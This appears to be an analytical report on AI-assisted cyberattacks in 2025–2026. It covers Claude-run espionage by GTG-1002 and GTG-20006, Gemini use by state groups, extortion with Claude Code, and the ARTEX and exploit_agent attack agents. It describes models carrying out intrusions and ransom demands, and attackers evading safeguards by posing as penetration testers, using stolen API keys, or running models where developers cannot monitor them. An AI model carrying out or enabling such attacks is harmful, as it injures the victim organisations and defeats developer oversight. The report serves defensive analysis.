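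At one technology company, Claude searched the databases, identified proprietary information and sorted it by its value to an intelligence service. It took passwords, system setup details and sensitive operational data from other victims. Anthropic doesn't name the victims or say how much the group stole. Claude kept detailed notes throughout, and the group seems to have passed its access to other teams for longer-term spying.

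### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Many security researchers were sceptical. One objection was that the group relied on open-source hacking tools, which defenders should find easier to detect than custom malware. Risky Business, a cybersecurity publication, replied that the new part was the framework directing the tools. It thought the campaign looked more like a research project on how to use AI for spying than a normal intelligence operation, and it would expect such a project to use open-source tools.

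Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, has said that the group put a lot of time and effort into the framework. That supports the reply, but it also weakens Anthropic's warning that less experienced groups could potentially mount similar attacks because the tools were so ordinary. If a well-resourced state group had to work hard to connect the tools, a weaker one would have struggled in 2025. Free software has since removed much of that obstacle.

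A more serious problem is that the report leaves out technical indicators, which are the internet addresses, file signatures and other traces that defenders use to recognise a particular intruder. Without them, a company can't search its own records for GTG-1002, and outside investigators can't check the number of victims. The report also doesn't present the evidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

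The figure of 80 to 90% is also hard to interpret. A model may send thousands of requests where a skilled person would send a few well-chosen ones. If Anthropic based the figure largely on the number of requests, it would exaggerate how much labour Claude saved.

Anthropic said it had notified the authorities and, where appropriate, the affected organisations, and had shared information with industry partners, so some outsiders may have been able to check parts of its account privately. The company's September 2026 report includes indicators for several newer cases, so defenders can at least look for those groups themselves.

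In *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting*, Uren (August 2026) called the GTG-1002 approach "error-prone and noisy, but sometimes successful". He thinks it was probably an experiment in how AI could support China's Ministry of State Security. If so, the group may not have minded that most of the 30 targets apparently kept it out, because it was also learning what the model could do.

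### Research and more convincing messages

The state-linked groups using Google's Gemini were less ambitious. In the last three months of 2025, they mainly used the model for research, writing and programming, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's February *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026).

UNC2970, a North Korean group whose members pose as corporate recruiters, used Gemini to research defence and cybersecurity companies. It looked up specific technical jobs and their salaries, which would help it write a believable job offer. The Iranian group APT42 gave Gemini a target's biography and used it to come up with a person or situation the target would likely respond to. APT42 also used Gemini to translate text and understand unfamiliar expressions. Clumsy language has often helped people recognise phishing, but it is becoming a less useful sign.

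It is usually difficult to tell whether such research leads to an attack. The Chinese group Temp.HEX collected information on individuals in Pakistan and on separatist organisations in several countries. Google didn't see the group attack those individuals, but it soon added similar targets in Pakistan to its campaign. The link was clearer with an attacker Google could not tie to any country. It used Gemini to look for email addresses and account details, and soon afterwards sent phishing messages to all of the accounts in a campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector.

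Even well-known groups asked for basic help. Attackers probably from China's APT41 repeatedly gave Gemini the instructions for open-source tools and asked it to explain them. Another Chinese group, UNC795, used the model several days a week to fix its code and do research. The group also tried to build an AI tool to examine programs for flaws. Gemini refused when the group tried to create things that broke Google's rules.

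Five months after Anthropic detected GTG-1002, Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded that no state-linked group had yet achieved "breakthrough capabilities". The most automated operation on record therefore came before many of the simpler ones. State-linked groups evidently advanced at different rates, so what one could do with Claude in 2025 is a poor guide to what the others were doing.

### Searching for flaws and hiding attacks

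By May 2026, Chinese and North Korean groups were taking more interest in using AI to find and exploit flaws. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reports that North Korea's APT45 sent AI models thousands of repetitive requests to analyse published flaws and check exploits for them. Google thinks the group could hardly have managed such a large collection of exploits without AI. However, readers can't tell from the number of requests how many exploits worked or whether APT45 used them against anyone.

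UNC2814, another group in the May report, used Gemini to help look for flaws in home and office routers and in file-transfer software. Some attackers tried giving a model a collection of more than 85,000 past flaws that a Chinese bug-reporting platform had gathered between 2010 and 2016. They hoped the examples would help the model examine code more like an experienced specialist.

Groups also used AI to make their attacks harder to trace or detect. China's APT27 used Gemini to speed up work on a program for managing many internet-connected devices. Google believes the group wanted to route its traffic through these devices to hide where the traffic came from. The program sent traffic through three devices in a row, whereas a VPN normally uses one.

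Attackers linked to Russia used AI to pad malware with harmless code in operations against Ukrainian organisations. One program checked 32 times whether the computer was set to daylight saving time, apparently to look like routine administrative software. Another program still contained the model's comments, which identified certain blocks of code that did nothing and helped Google work out what the padding was for.

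The same report describes an early sign that attack agents are spreading beyond GTG-1002. A suspected Chinese attacker used two freely available agent systems against a Japanese technology company and a large East Asian cybersecurity platform. One agent stored information about the target and chose which tool to use next, while the other looked for flaws and checked them. Google doesn't report that the attacker got in. It adds that most attackers still used AI most often for research and troubleshooting.

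### The GTG-20006 campaign

In September 2026 Anthropic described a Russian espionage campaign that used AI at every stage. It calls the attackers GTG-20006 and says its findings are consistent with public reports linking them to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for the Russian group behind the SolarWinds operation. One operator, a Russian speaker, used the name "JackPoterz".

The group targeted more than 20 organisations, including ministries, embassies, intelligence bodies, think tanks and defence companies. Most were in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, but some were as far away as Southeast Asia. The group was particularly interested in military drones and the companies that supply parts for them.

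People chose each target and reviewed what the group stole. Otherwise, they mainly improved the written instructions that guided the AI agents. The agents researched and registered web addresses for phishing, set up the servers, sent the messages and watched for victims who fell for them. The agents also ran some of the intrusions, collecting passwords and moving through networks under an operator's direction. Once the group had access to an account, scheduled jobs automatically renewed the stolen login and copied files from the victim's cloud storage.

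The malware-rewriting agents were part of the same system. Anthropic argues that such agents let capable attackers outpace defenders, "at least in theory". But the group also stole a lot without relying on malware, for example by tricking people into approving logins to their email accounts.

Some of the targets were hard to reach directly, so the group broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi. It redirected guests' internet traffic to its own servers and tried to get malware onto their computers and phones. It then combined information from the hotels' systems with data from the guests' devices to decide whom to pursue, and was particularly interested in Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers. Microsoft had independently reported on at least this part of the campaign in July, under the name CaptiveCrunch.

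The thefts were extensive:

| Victim | What the group took |
|---|---|
| At least two makers of drone parts | The contents of company mailboxes |
| Developer of a drone vision system | A complete software development kit |
| At least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office | Email records |
| A North African government technology authority | More than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on over half a million companies |
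| WhatsApp users, including at least two former senior Ukrainian officials as targets | Conversations in Russian and Ukrainian |

The group spent several days taking the drone vision system apart. It recovered the system's design and component list, learned which suppliers the system depended on, and found details of a product the company hadn't announced. The group also found weaknesses in camera-streaming services that let it watch victims' live video.

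Anthropic mentions no model errors in this campaign. The models were mostly newer than those GTG-1002 used and may have made fewer errors. But Anthropic gives no count of failed attempts, and its report concentrates on what the attackers achieved, so the lack of reported errors is weak evidence that the agents had become reliable.

### A quieter use of AI

A group that the security company Bitdefender calls SilkParasite used AI to develop malware, rather than to break in. Bitdefender has medium confidence that the group is linked to China. SilkParasite spied on governments in Central Asia, including Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and Turkmenistan, using seven families of malware that control victims' computers remotely, five of which researchers had not documented before.

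The evidence that the group used AI is indirect because Bitdefender examined the malware, not the group's conversations with a model. It found leftover test functions and placeholder encryption keys, which are typical signs of AI-written code. Two of the programs also had the same overall design but were written in different programming languages. Bitdefender suspects that the group wrote one specification and had AI implement it in each language, but acknowledges that the similarity isn't conclusive.

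Uren considers this the first convincing example of a competent spying group making AI part of its normal work. SilkParasite kept each program small, added functions only when it needed them and regularly changed its servers and encryption. These practices make an intruder harder to find and remove, but they take a lot of programming. AI let the group keep them up across more kinds of malware, so that it would matter less if one were detected.

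### Groups that want their own agents

The Chinese-linked group UNC6508 spied on academic, medical and military research institutions in North America. Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley’s AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off—for Cybercriminals* describes how the group broke into a victim's cloud systems and used the victim's computing power to run open-source models there, which let it avoid monitoring by model developers. Google could report the case because it was tracking the intrusions themselves.

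Google's September report also covers groups that continued to use Gemini more openly. China's APT24 used it at every stage of its attacks, then for propaganda and researching how to leak stolen data anonymously to journalists and social media influencers, according to SecurityWeek. The North Korean group UNC1069 used AI to support its cryptocurrency thefts. APT42 had moved on from writing phishing messages. Ynetnews' *Google*, an article on the September findings, reports that the group used models to help build its attack infrastructure and tried to take apart software licensing systems to get past companies' defences.

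Several reports suggest that Chinese groups are building their own attack agents. In September, Google reported that one espionage group had tried to design an agent that could observe a target, evaluate options and examine the target's systems. According to CyberInsider, the group got no further than the attempt. SecurityWeek mentions a Chinese group that was experimenting with AI programming tools to automate both break-ins and the work that follows them. In November, Google described a China-linked group that was building an automated attack framework, probably for espionage (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*).

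The builders are unnamed, so these accounts may concern one group or several. They are good evidence that someone is trying to build such a system, but not of how well it works. GTG-1002 remains the better evidence of what a Chinese state group can do with an agent, since its framework broke into real organisations a year earlier. But that framework depended on Claude, so Anthropic could shut it down by banning the group's accounts. A group with its own framework could switch to another model, including one that no developer monitors.

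In its November report, Google also describes what it believes is the first attack that AI carried out without human involvement at any stage. The system, which Google calls exploit_agent, watches for changes to widely used software. When a company publishes a fix, the system works out what was wrong, writes an exploit and uses it. Its victims included French media, entertainment and education websites.

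Google has not linked exploit_agent to a state. Its operators left comments in Russian, which are evidence of the language they speak but not of whom they work for. As Otto notes, the system is fast but leaves obvious traces. An intelligence service could use something similar to break into many organisations in the days after a fix comes out, but it would have to accept that some would notice.

### How much the groups gained

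These groups could already spy on companies and governments, so a fair measure of AI's effect would compare the same team with and without it. No company has published a direct comparison, but the GTG-1002 report allows a rough estimate because Anthropic puts the human share of the effort at 10 to 20%.

If people would otherwise have done all of the work, the same team could have handled five to ten times as many targets with Claude. The gain is smaller if some of Claude's work was unnecessary, and a skilled person wouldn't have followed every false lead that Claude did.

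| Share of Claude's work that people would otherwise have had to do | Gain if Claude did 80% of the total | Gain if Claude did 90% of the total |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 5 times as many targets | 10 times |
| Half | 3 times | 5.5 times |
| A quarter | 2 times | About 3 times |

The estimates leave out the time the group spent building its framework, although it could reuse the framework. They also cover only the number of targets. Anthropic gives no example of Claude getting GTG-1002 into an organisation that the group's hackers could not have entered themselves.

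The groups in Google's February report probably gained much less. Looking up salaries or translating an email saves a few hours of an operation that may last months. APT45's work on exploits could matter more, because a group with many working exploits can attack whichever systems a target has failed to update. To estimate the gain, Google would need to know how many of the exploits worked and how many APT45 had before.

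It is harder to judge how much AI helped GTG-20006. If the group is Midnight Blizzard, it had already spent months undetected inside US government departments before AI could have helped it much. Anthropic thinks a campaign like this would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier, but a Russian intelligence service can employ such people. The main benefit of AI was probably that fewer operators could handle phishing, hotel networks, stolen accounts and the analysis of drone software at the same time.

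Using agents to rewrite malware may help the group stay hidden as well as work faster. Suppose its programmers used to need two weeks to replace a program that security products could detect, and agents can do it in a day. Each detection would then give defenders 13 fewer days of relief. Anthropic doesn't say how long the group took before or after it had AI, so the size of this advantage is unknown.

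SilkParasite appears to have gained something similar with much less automation. Bitdefender has published the indicators that defenders need to recognise the group's programs. Publishing them would once have set the group back significantly, but Uren expects it to return fairly quickly with new programs.

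## AI in ransomware, extortion and freely available attack tools

The same AI model may change a criminal gang's work more than an intelligence service's, because gangs have less money and fewer specialists. How much it changes depends on whether the model does work the criminals could have done themselves with more time or supplies knowledge they lack, and there are recent cases of both. Since the summer of 2026, criminals have also been able to download a complete attack agent called ARTEX for free.

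### Extortion with fewer people

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that one person had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations in about a month. The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The attacker threatened to publish the stolen files instead of encrypting them, and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. Claude helped with the break-ins, chose which files to copy, suggested ransom amounts based on the victims' financial records and wrote the ransom notes.

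A ransomware service such as Medusa divides this work among developers, access brokers, affiliates and negotiators. In the 2025 case, AI replaced most of those people. It also tailored each demand to the victim, as Carlini and colleagues had predicted three months earlier. But the targets were organisations, which criminals were already extorting. The demand for $500,000 also does not show that anyone paid.

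In September 2026 Anthropic reported larger thefts by suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, who had taken more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including hundreds of thousands of national identity numbers and millions of payment card records. They also reached an airline's systems, which held tens of millions of passenger records. In another break-in, they started with one stolen login token, which lets a program into an account without a password, and had full control of the victim's cloud systems about three hours later.

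AI probably saved the most labour when one victim led to many others. One affiliate broke into a software provider and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers, then took about 34 hours to copy more than 2,100 sets of login tokens for over 40 companies. AI agents did nearly all of this work. Without them, someone would have had to work out how the provider stored each customer's data and write the programs to extract it.

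Other parts of the operation relied on older automation. A French-speaking affiliate used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and access keys that developers had left in the code. An ordinary scanning program can do that. This search and a similar one on a code-sharing site gave him initial access to most of his confirmed victims' systems, so some of these thefts might have happened without a language model.

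The affiliates made money by demanding ransoms, selling stolen card details and reselling access to victims' systems. One attacker claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies that he had also broken into and extorted. A gang with several sources of income depends less on any one victim paying.

### Expertise the criminals lacked

Anthropic's August 2025 report also described a seller who offered ransomware for $400 to $1,200 but apparently couldn't have written its harder parts, such as the encryption, without Claude. The seller probably gained more than the buyers, who could already get ransomware from established services. Buyers also risked getting faulty encryption, like that in FunkLocker and RALord, because a seller who doesn't understand encryption can't check that it works.

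The criminal zero-day exploit that Google reported in May 2026 was more advanced. It bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular open-source program for managing computers through a web browser. An attacker would still have needed a valid username and password, so the exploit was useful mainly to criminals who already had stolen login details.

Google Threat Intelligence Group has high confidence that AI helped find the flaw and write the exploit, although it doesn't believe the criminals used Gemini. The code had tutorial-style explanatory comments, a textbook layout and a severity score that the model had apparently made up. These features are good evidence that a model wrote the exploit, but weaker evidence that it found the flaw.

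Google's evidence for that is the type of flaw. The program's developer had written in an exception that contradicted the login rules. Conventional scanners tend to miss such mistakes because they look for crashes and unsafe input. A language model can often infer what the programmer intended and detect the contradiction, though a human expert could have noticed it too. Google also describes the criminals as prominent and working together, so AI didn't enable beginners to find a zero-day, though it may have saved the criminals a specialist's fee.

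The group with the two Chinese undergraduates is closer to that. A small team with its experience could not normally search for flaws day and night, as the group's agents did. Anthropic classes the operation as espionage rather than crime. The group targeted about 50 organisations and took student records from an education-technology company, as well as names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

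### The 3AM attack on schools

A ransomware affiliate may know how to break into one network but lack the patience or knowledge to connect it to another. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* describes an attack that Bitdefender investigated in the UK. An affiliate of the 3AM ransomware service broke into a school, then linked its network to those of other schools so that accounts from one could log in to another. Such a link needs matching settings on both sides, and one wrong detail stops it from working.

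Bitdefender thinks a person chose each task while a language model handled the errors. On September 13 the attacker ran a command and repeated it unchanged 41 seconds later. The attacker tried a version with one small change 49 seconds after that, then a complete rewrite for a different tool after another 47 seconds. A person would normally need longer for the rewrite than for the small change. Over nine retries, the delay was always between 40 and 101 seconds, however much the attacker had changed, but moving on to a new task took minutes.

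Some commands for the school's backup software also didn't match the manufacturer's instructions, a typical mistake for a model generating commands without looking them up. The evidence is indirect, though. Baciu acknowledges that Bitdefender couldn't examine the attacker's computer, so it doesn't know which model the attacker used or whether a person was copying commands back and forth. Someone with a collection of prepared commands might produce a similar rhythm.

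Apart from the program that encrypted the files, the attacker used only existing tools, some built into Windows and a few publicly available. In this case AI seems to have supplied the skills of a competent network administrator. According to Bitdefender, a new link between two networks is rare and easy to detect. But a school would need someone to see the alert and act before the encryption began.

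### ARTEX

All these criminals had to arrange their own way of using AI. ARTEX, a free program for penetration testing, has made that much easier. A user gives it a goal in ordinary language, and its agents turn the goal into commands, run them, and add the machines and flaws they find to a shared map of the target. ARTEX doesn't include a language model, so the user connects it to one of their choice.

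A developer using the name "Autumn-27" published ARTEX on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026). *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) dates the release to August and reports that journalists have identified the developer as a Chinese cybersecurity engineer. Attackers were using ARTEX by August at the latest. The developer withdrew it on October 8, saying he had meant it for authorised testing and denying responsibility for crimes others committed with it.

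By then it was too late to stop ARTEX from spreading, because other people had copied, modified and translated it. A commercial version, ARTEX PRO, was also available. In early November researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels that anyone could reach over the internet. The FBI thinks the total number of installations is probably much higher, since many will be on private networks. Some users are presumably professional testers, students or researchers studying the tool rather than attackers.

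The FBI's alert and CISA both call ARTEX's components "super intelligence (SI) agents", by which they mean ordinary AI agents. AI researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human. Most ARTEX attackers use relatively cheap models, so the agencies' wording makes the attacks sound much more exotic than they are.

### What ARTEX changes

According to the FBI, some attackers using ARTEX went from first targeting an organisation to gaining administrator privileges in less than three hours. Microsoft and Canadian officials give the same figure, but all three sources may be describing some of the same incidents, so it isn't clear how many attacks were this fast. CrowdStrike's average of 29 minutes isn't directly comparable, because it is timed from when an intruder already controls a machine.

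ARTEX sends a lot of traffic, which may set off alarms, but it can finish before defenders have agreed on a response. In one case in the FBI's records, AI agents tried to reach the servers that control a network's accounts, but security software blocked them. The agents had also checked which Windows machines lacked that software.

ARTEX is particularly good at breaking into side systems, including websites for suppliers, the servers behind mobile apps, tools for sales staff and old services that nobody has switched off. Organisations usually guard these less carefully than their main products. The weaknesses are often basic, such as weak administrator passwords, passwords left in a web page's code and services that require no login.

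A human attacker with a week to break into a bank would probably concentrate on a few promising systems, while agents can also check dozens of unpromising ones with little extra effort. This supports part of the neglected-targets argument, although the neglected target here is a forgotten supplier website, whose owner may be a large bank that criminals have attacked for years.

The best-known victims so far are in South Korea, where financially motivated attackers stole roughly 67,000 people's personal information from financial institutions. In October 2026, a criminal group called Storm-3358 also began using ARTEX against financial organisations, according to Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026).

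Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) describes machine-speed intrusions as "a new paradigm". CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) is more cautious. It concludes that ARTEX and similar tools, including Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and Cyber Strike AI, let attackers work faster, target more organisations and try more ways into each one, but don't change their techniques or the flaws they exploit. The two positions are compatible, because a familiar attack may require a very different defence when it takes three hours instead of three weeks.

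CISA has responded to "numerous" incidents involving these tools at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. It declined to say how many federal agencies attackers had breached with them (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies*). Several US departments disclosed breaches that autumn, but AI was not necessarily involved in each one.

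Such attacks are hard to count. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), an alert dated December 5, says that ARTEX sometimes leaves its name in file names or web traffic. Attackers can easily change these labels, and some disguise their traffic as an authorised security test. Investigators are therefore more likely to recognise ARTEX when its user is careless. The alert calls ARTEX one example of a broader shift towards largely automated attacks, and mentions campaigns against governments and law enforcement since at least October.

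### Who uses ARTEX

The FBI warns that people with minimal technical expertise can use ARTEX to run complex attacks on several targets at once. The tool's design makes this plausible, but most of the users investigators have named are experienced. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) lists six groups: Storm-0940, Storm-3358, Onyx Sleet, Pearl Sleet, Crystal Typhoon and Salt Typhoon. Microsoft uses "Typhoon" for groups linked to China and "Sleet" for groups linked to North Korea.

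ARTEX gave these groups throughput uplift by speeding up what they already did, such as exploring networks, attacking passwords and breaking into web applications. Beginners may also benefit, but security companies can identify a group they have followed for years more easily than a newcomer. Nobody has yet published a well-documented case of a complete novice using ARTEX to break into a well-defended organisation.

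States and criminals now both use ARTEX, a free tool, so investigators who find traces of it can't infer much about who was using it. The tool's Chinese origin doesn't help identify the user either, since anyone can download it and switch its interface between English, Korean, Mandarin, Spanish and Japanese.

### The ConnectWise attack

ConnectWise sells software to companies that manage other organisations' computers. Its Cloud Backup service could log in to customers' Microsoft 365 tenants, their separate areas in Microsoft's cloud. In October 2026 attackers took over some of the identities ConnectWise's applications use to log in. Microsoft attributes the attack to Storm-0940, which it considers a Chinese state group, in *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026).

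The group probably did not gain access to all of the more than 2,250 downstream tenants it targeted. One version of the FBI's November alert states that the attack "enabled access to more than 2,250 downstream tenants", but JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), which reproduces the alert six days after its date, has "attempted sign-ins" instead. The FBI apparently corrected the sentence. Coker's *Microsoft* (2026), an article on the company's findings, also describes attempts to sign in to more than 2,250 tenants, at a rate of 2,900 attempts a minute.

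The number of successful sign-ins is less certain. Coker reports that Microsoft found "multiple" customers whose systems the attackers had explored or altered, for example by adding credentials that would let them return. According to *UNC7017 Uses Compromised ConnectWise Credential*, a note from the IT services firm Capstone Technologies Group, a group called UNC7017 signed in to 173 tenants. If UNC7017 is Storm-0940 under another name and the count is complete, the attackers got into about 8% of the tenants they tried, though signing in doesn't mean that they stole anything.

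The attack affected many more organisations than the attackers broke into. ConnectWise's chief technology officer spoke of helping thousands of affected partners (Haranas, 2026, *ConnectWise CTO On Cloud Backup Cyberattack*). Many of them will have suffered mainly because ConnectWise switched off its backup service while it investigated whether the attackers had full access to customers' systems. *ConnectWise Shuts Off Cloud Services* (Palmer, 2026) reported that possibility on October 19. ConnectWise found no sign that the attackers had touched the stored backups.

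It is hard to tell how much AI contributed. At 2,900 attempts a minute, the attackers could try every tenant in 47 seconds, but a simple script can do that too. The agents probably contributed most by exploring systems and deciding what to try next. Storm-0940 often gained privileged access to an organisation in under three hours, whereas ConnectWise noticed suspicious activity on October 15 and discovered only on October 17 that someone was misusing its application identities.

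### exploit_agent

An ARTEX user still has to pick a target. The operators of exploit_agent, the fully automated system that Google described in November, seem to have left that choice to the software, which attacks websites that haven't yet installed a newly published fix.

Otto reports that exploit_agent uses several AI agents and combines frontier models with models that the operators run themselves. Investigators also found programs for exploring a victim's network, guessing passwords and installing webshells, which are hidden programs that let an attacker return to a website later. One program deleted webshells that rival attackers had installed, so the operators expected at least some of their victims to have been broken into already.

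Google thinks others are highly likely to use such systems, because they are easy to set up and adapt to new exploits. But many attackers who try to write exploits with AI still fail. After the developers of PHP, a programming language behind many websites, fixed two flaws on October 21, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most didn't work and were probably written by AI. A system like exploit_agent can immediately test whether its exploit works, which someone who only copies code from a chatbot may not do.

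Otto also cites Google's count of zero-days that attackers had used, which was 22 in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier that year and an average of eight per month in 2025. The count doesn't separate flaws that attackers found with AI from those found without it. Defenders' use of AI might also have raised the number by helping them notice attacks they would previously have missed.

### Which victims AI exposed

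Some of these victims would have been harmed even if the attackers had not used AI, and the number who might have escaped varies from case to case.

| Case | Probable victims even without AI | Victims who might have escaped |
|---|---|---|
| Extortion of 17 organisations | The few that one person could have attacked by hand | The others, unless another criminal found them |
| 3AM | The first school | The schools the attacker reached from it |
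| Attacks with ARTEX | Organisations with weaknesses in their main systems | Organisations whose only serious weakness was in a side system |
| ConnectWise | ConnectWise itself | Customers who would have had time to block the attackers |
| exploit_agent | Websites that never install fixes | Websites that install fixes after a few weeks |

If the extortionist could have handled only four victims a month without Claude, for example, that person would not have attacked the other 13 of the 17. But any organisation that one criminal can enter easily is at risk from others too, so other criminals might have attacked some of the 13 anyway, at a different time.

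The effect of speed is easier to estimate. Suppose half of websites install a fix within 43 days, the median in Verizon's data for flaws already under attack, and that a constant share of the still-vulnerable sites install it each day. An attacker who needs 30 days to write an exploit will find about 62% of the sites still vulnerable, while one who needs a day will find 98%. More than a third of the sites are therefore exposed only to the faster attacker.

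The owners of those sites were doing a reasonable job by the old standard. The real share may be smaller, since some websites update themselves and good exploit writers could sometimes work within days even before they had AI. But the Mandiant figures that Xiao and colleagues cite show that a month was realistic for many flaws.

None of these cases closely resembles the blackmail of a private individual whose messages reveal an affair. The attackers mostly targeted organisations, and when they took individuals' data, they took it in bulk from a company or agency. That fits the idea that small victims become worthwhile only when criminals can also automate the negotiation and payment. Such cases could also be happening unnoticed, because a person who quietly pays a blackmailer doesn't ask a company like Microsoft or Bitdefender to investigate.

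### Why controls on frontier models are not enough

Developers can refuse to release their most capable models, limit them to approved users and ban customers who misuse them. A ban stopped GTG-1002 because its framework depended on Claude, but an ARTEX user can connect the program to another model.

Most ARTEX attackers have little need for frontier models. The FBI reports that Chinese models, especially the DeepSeek Flash family, are the most common on the ARTEX installations that attackers control. These models are fairly capable and cheap, and they show no sign of refusing when the user presents the attack as a penetration test. An American rule about the next Claude or GPT model would not affect these attackers.

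DeepSeek V4-Pro couldn't finish The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack, but an attacker who doesn't mind who the victim is can try many organisations and pursue the easiest. If each real attempt cost $1.19, as AISI's runs with that model did, and only 2% succeeded, each success would cost about $60. That is roughly a third of what GPT-6.2 Astra cost on a much harder network.

An attacker who wants to breach one particular hardened target needs a model that can do it, so restrictions on the best models can delay him. These restrictions therefore protect a well-defended weapons maker more than a clinic with a forgotten web page and a weak password.

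Criminals' behaviour suggests that they value the restricted models. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to gain access to an unreleased version of Claude. He tried more than a dozen approaches, and all failed. Only one case of misuse in Anthropic's September report, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. Attackers may have found the safeguards on these models too strong, or managed well enough with weaker models.

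Attackers can also get round a developer's checks on new customers by using somebody else's account. ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's access key to attack other organisations for about three weeks, and a hacktivist worked for a month using only stolen keys. The owner gets the bill, and the attacks appear to come from a genuine customer. Greig reports that Amazon found groups using ARTEX to steal such keys, then paying for more searches with them. To catch these attackers, a developer has to monitor what an account does as well as check who opened it.

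The withdrawal of ARTEX from GitHub also had little effect. Even if every website removed its copies, attackers could use Cairn or PentAGI, which do similar work and, like ARTEX, have lawful uses in professional testing. In a report that Greig mentions, Amazon linked Cairn to Chinese hackers who broke into several Asian universities and allegedly used it to discover a zero-day vulnerability.

Many of the remaining precautions are up to the organisations that attackers target. In its December alert, the FBI recommends that they list all their side systems, replace permanent passwords for software with ones that soon expire, and let their systems cancel stolen credentials and disconnect affected machines automatically. Unlike a bank, which can assign people to this, a clinic may have to rely on the company that manages its computers. The ConnectWise attackers were trying to reach customers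 through that kind of company.

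## Whether more organisations, and different ones, are being attacked

Cases such as the ConnectWise and 3AM attacks show what some attackers have done with AI, but not whether attacks have become more common. If AI makes break-ins cheaper, there should be more victims. If Carlini and colleagues are right about neglected targets, a growing share of those victims should be small or obscure. Testing these predictions requires counts of victims, and nobody has a complete count.

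### What each count misses

AI developers see only their own users' activity. Security companies know most about their clients, so a clinic that can't afford them rarely appears in their figures. Verizon has a wider view because it pools records from police forces, incident-response firms and national response teams, but its totals depend partly on who contributes each year.

Some analysts count the victims that ransomware gangs name on their leak sites. Gangs mainly name victims who haven't paid, so the count can rise just because more victims refuse to pay. In Sophos's surveys, 56% of victims paid in 2024 and 48% in 2026. If gangs attacked 1,000 organisations in each of those years and named everyone who refused, the leak sites would list 440 victims in 2024 and 520 in 2026, an increase of 18%.

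Surveys can reach victims who never appear on a leak site. But the companies that run them usually question IT and security staff, which a five-person clinic doesn't have, and they leave out private individuals altogether. Attacks on the people the neglected-targets argument is about could therefore rise sharply without changing the survey results.

### The accounts Anthropic banned

Anthropic's year-long study of 832 banned accounts records how some attackers use AI, but not how many people they harm. The attackers used Claude to prepare tools such as malware on 67.3% of the accounts, and to move through breached networks on only 6.5%.

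The share of attackers that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months of the year to 56% in the second. Its risk score adds up the threat an attacker seems to pose, the model's contribution and the actual or potential damage. Most of the increase was probably a shift from low to medium risk, since fewer than 1% of the 793 Anthropic cases that Verizon studied were high or critical. Attackers also shifted their use of Claude towards later stages of their operations. Its use for finding valid accounts inside a network rose by 8.9%, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6%.

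Anthropic acknowledges that better detection may explain part of the increase. Detection could explain all of it only if the company had become about two and a half times better at catching and documenting the riskier attackers, relative to the rest, which seems a lot for six months. But the score also includes what the model contributed, so an attacker who asked for the same help twice could score higher the second time because Claude had improved.

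Anthropic also writes that the number of attackers using AI is growing. That is very likely true, but a rising share of risky accounts in a selected sample can't show it. The study also doesn't trace attackers to their victims, so it can't show whether the riskier group broke into more organisations.

### More flaws under attack

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) looks at the software that attackers exploit rather than at the attackers' accounts. It examines records from January 2025 to August 2026 and concludes that AI was measurably changing how fast people find and exploit flaws.

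*The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) gives the monthly averages. If the totals include zero-days, subtracting those gives the number of flaws that attackers first used after a fix was available.

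| Exploited flaws per month | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10.5 | 18 |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| Flaws with a fix already available | 2.5 | 7 |

Attacks on flaws that had a fix nearly tripled, while zero-days rose by about a third. This fits Google's view that the growth came mostly from attackers quickly exploiting published flaws. It also fits Xiao and colleagues' tests, in which Mythos Preview could turn a published fix into an exploit within hours.

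August accounts for 22 of the 2026 zero-days, according to Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*. Without August, the monthly average for 2026 falls to between nine and ten, not far above the 2025 level. If zero-days turned up independently at eight a month, chance would produce a month with 22 or more only about once in 30,000 months. But they aren't independent, because one gang may use several together, and investigators who examine one attack closely may find more than one flaw. One month is too little data to establish a new level.

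Earlier counts don't show a steady rise either. Google counted 90 zero-days in 2025, down from a record of 100, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Threat Intelligence Group warns enterprise systems increasingly targeted by zero-day exploits* (2026). An average of 11 a month would come to 132 in a full year, well above that record. Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that it may not know of every zero-day and that its numbers can change as it discovers past incidents. If it finds more from 2025, the increase will look smaller.

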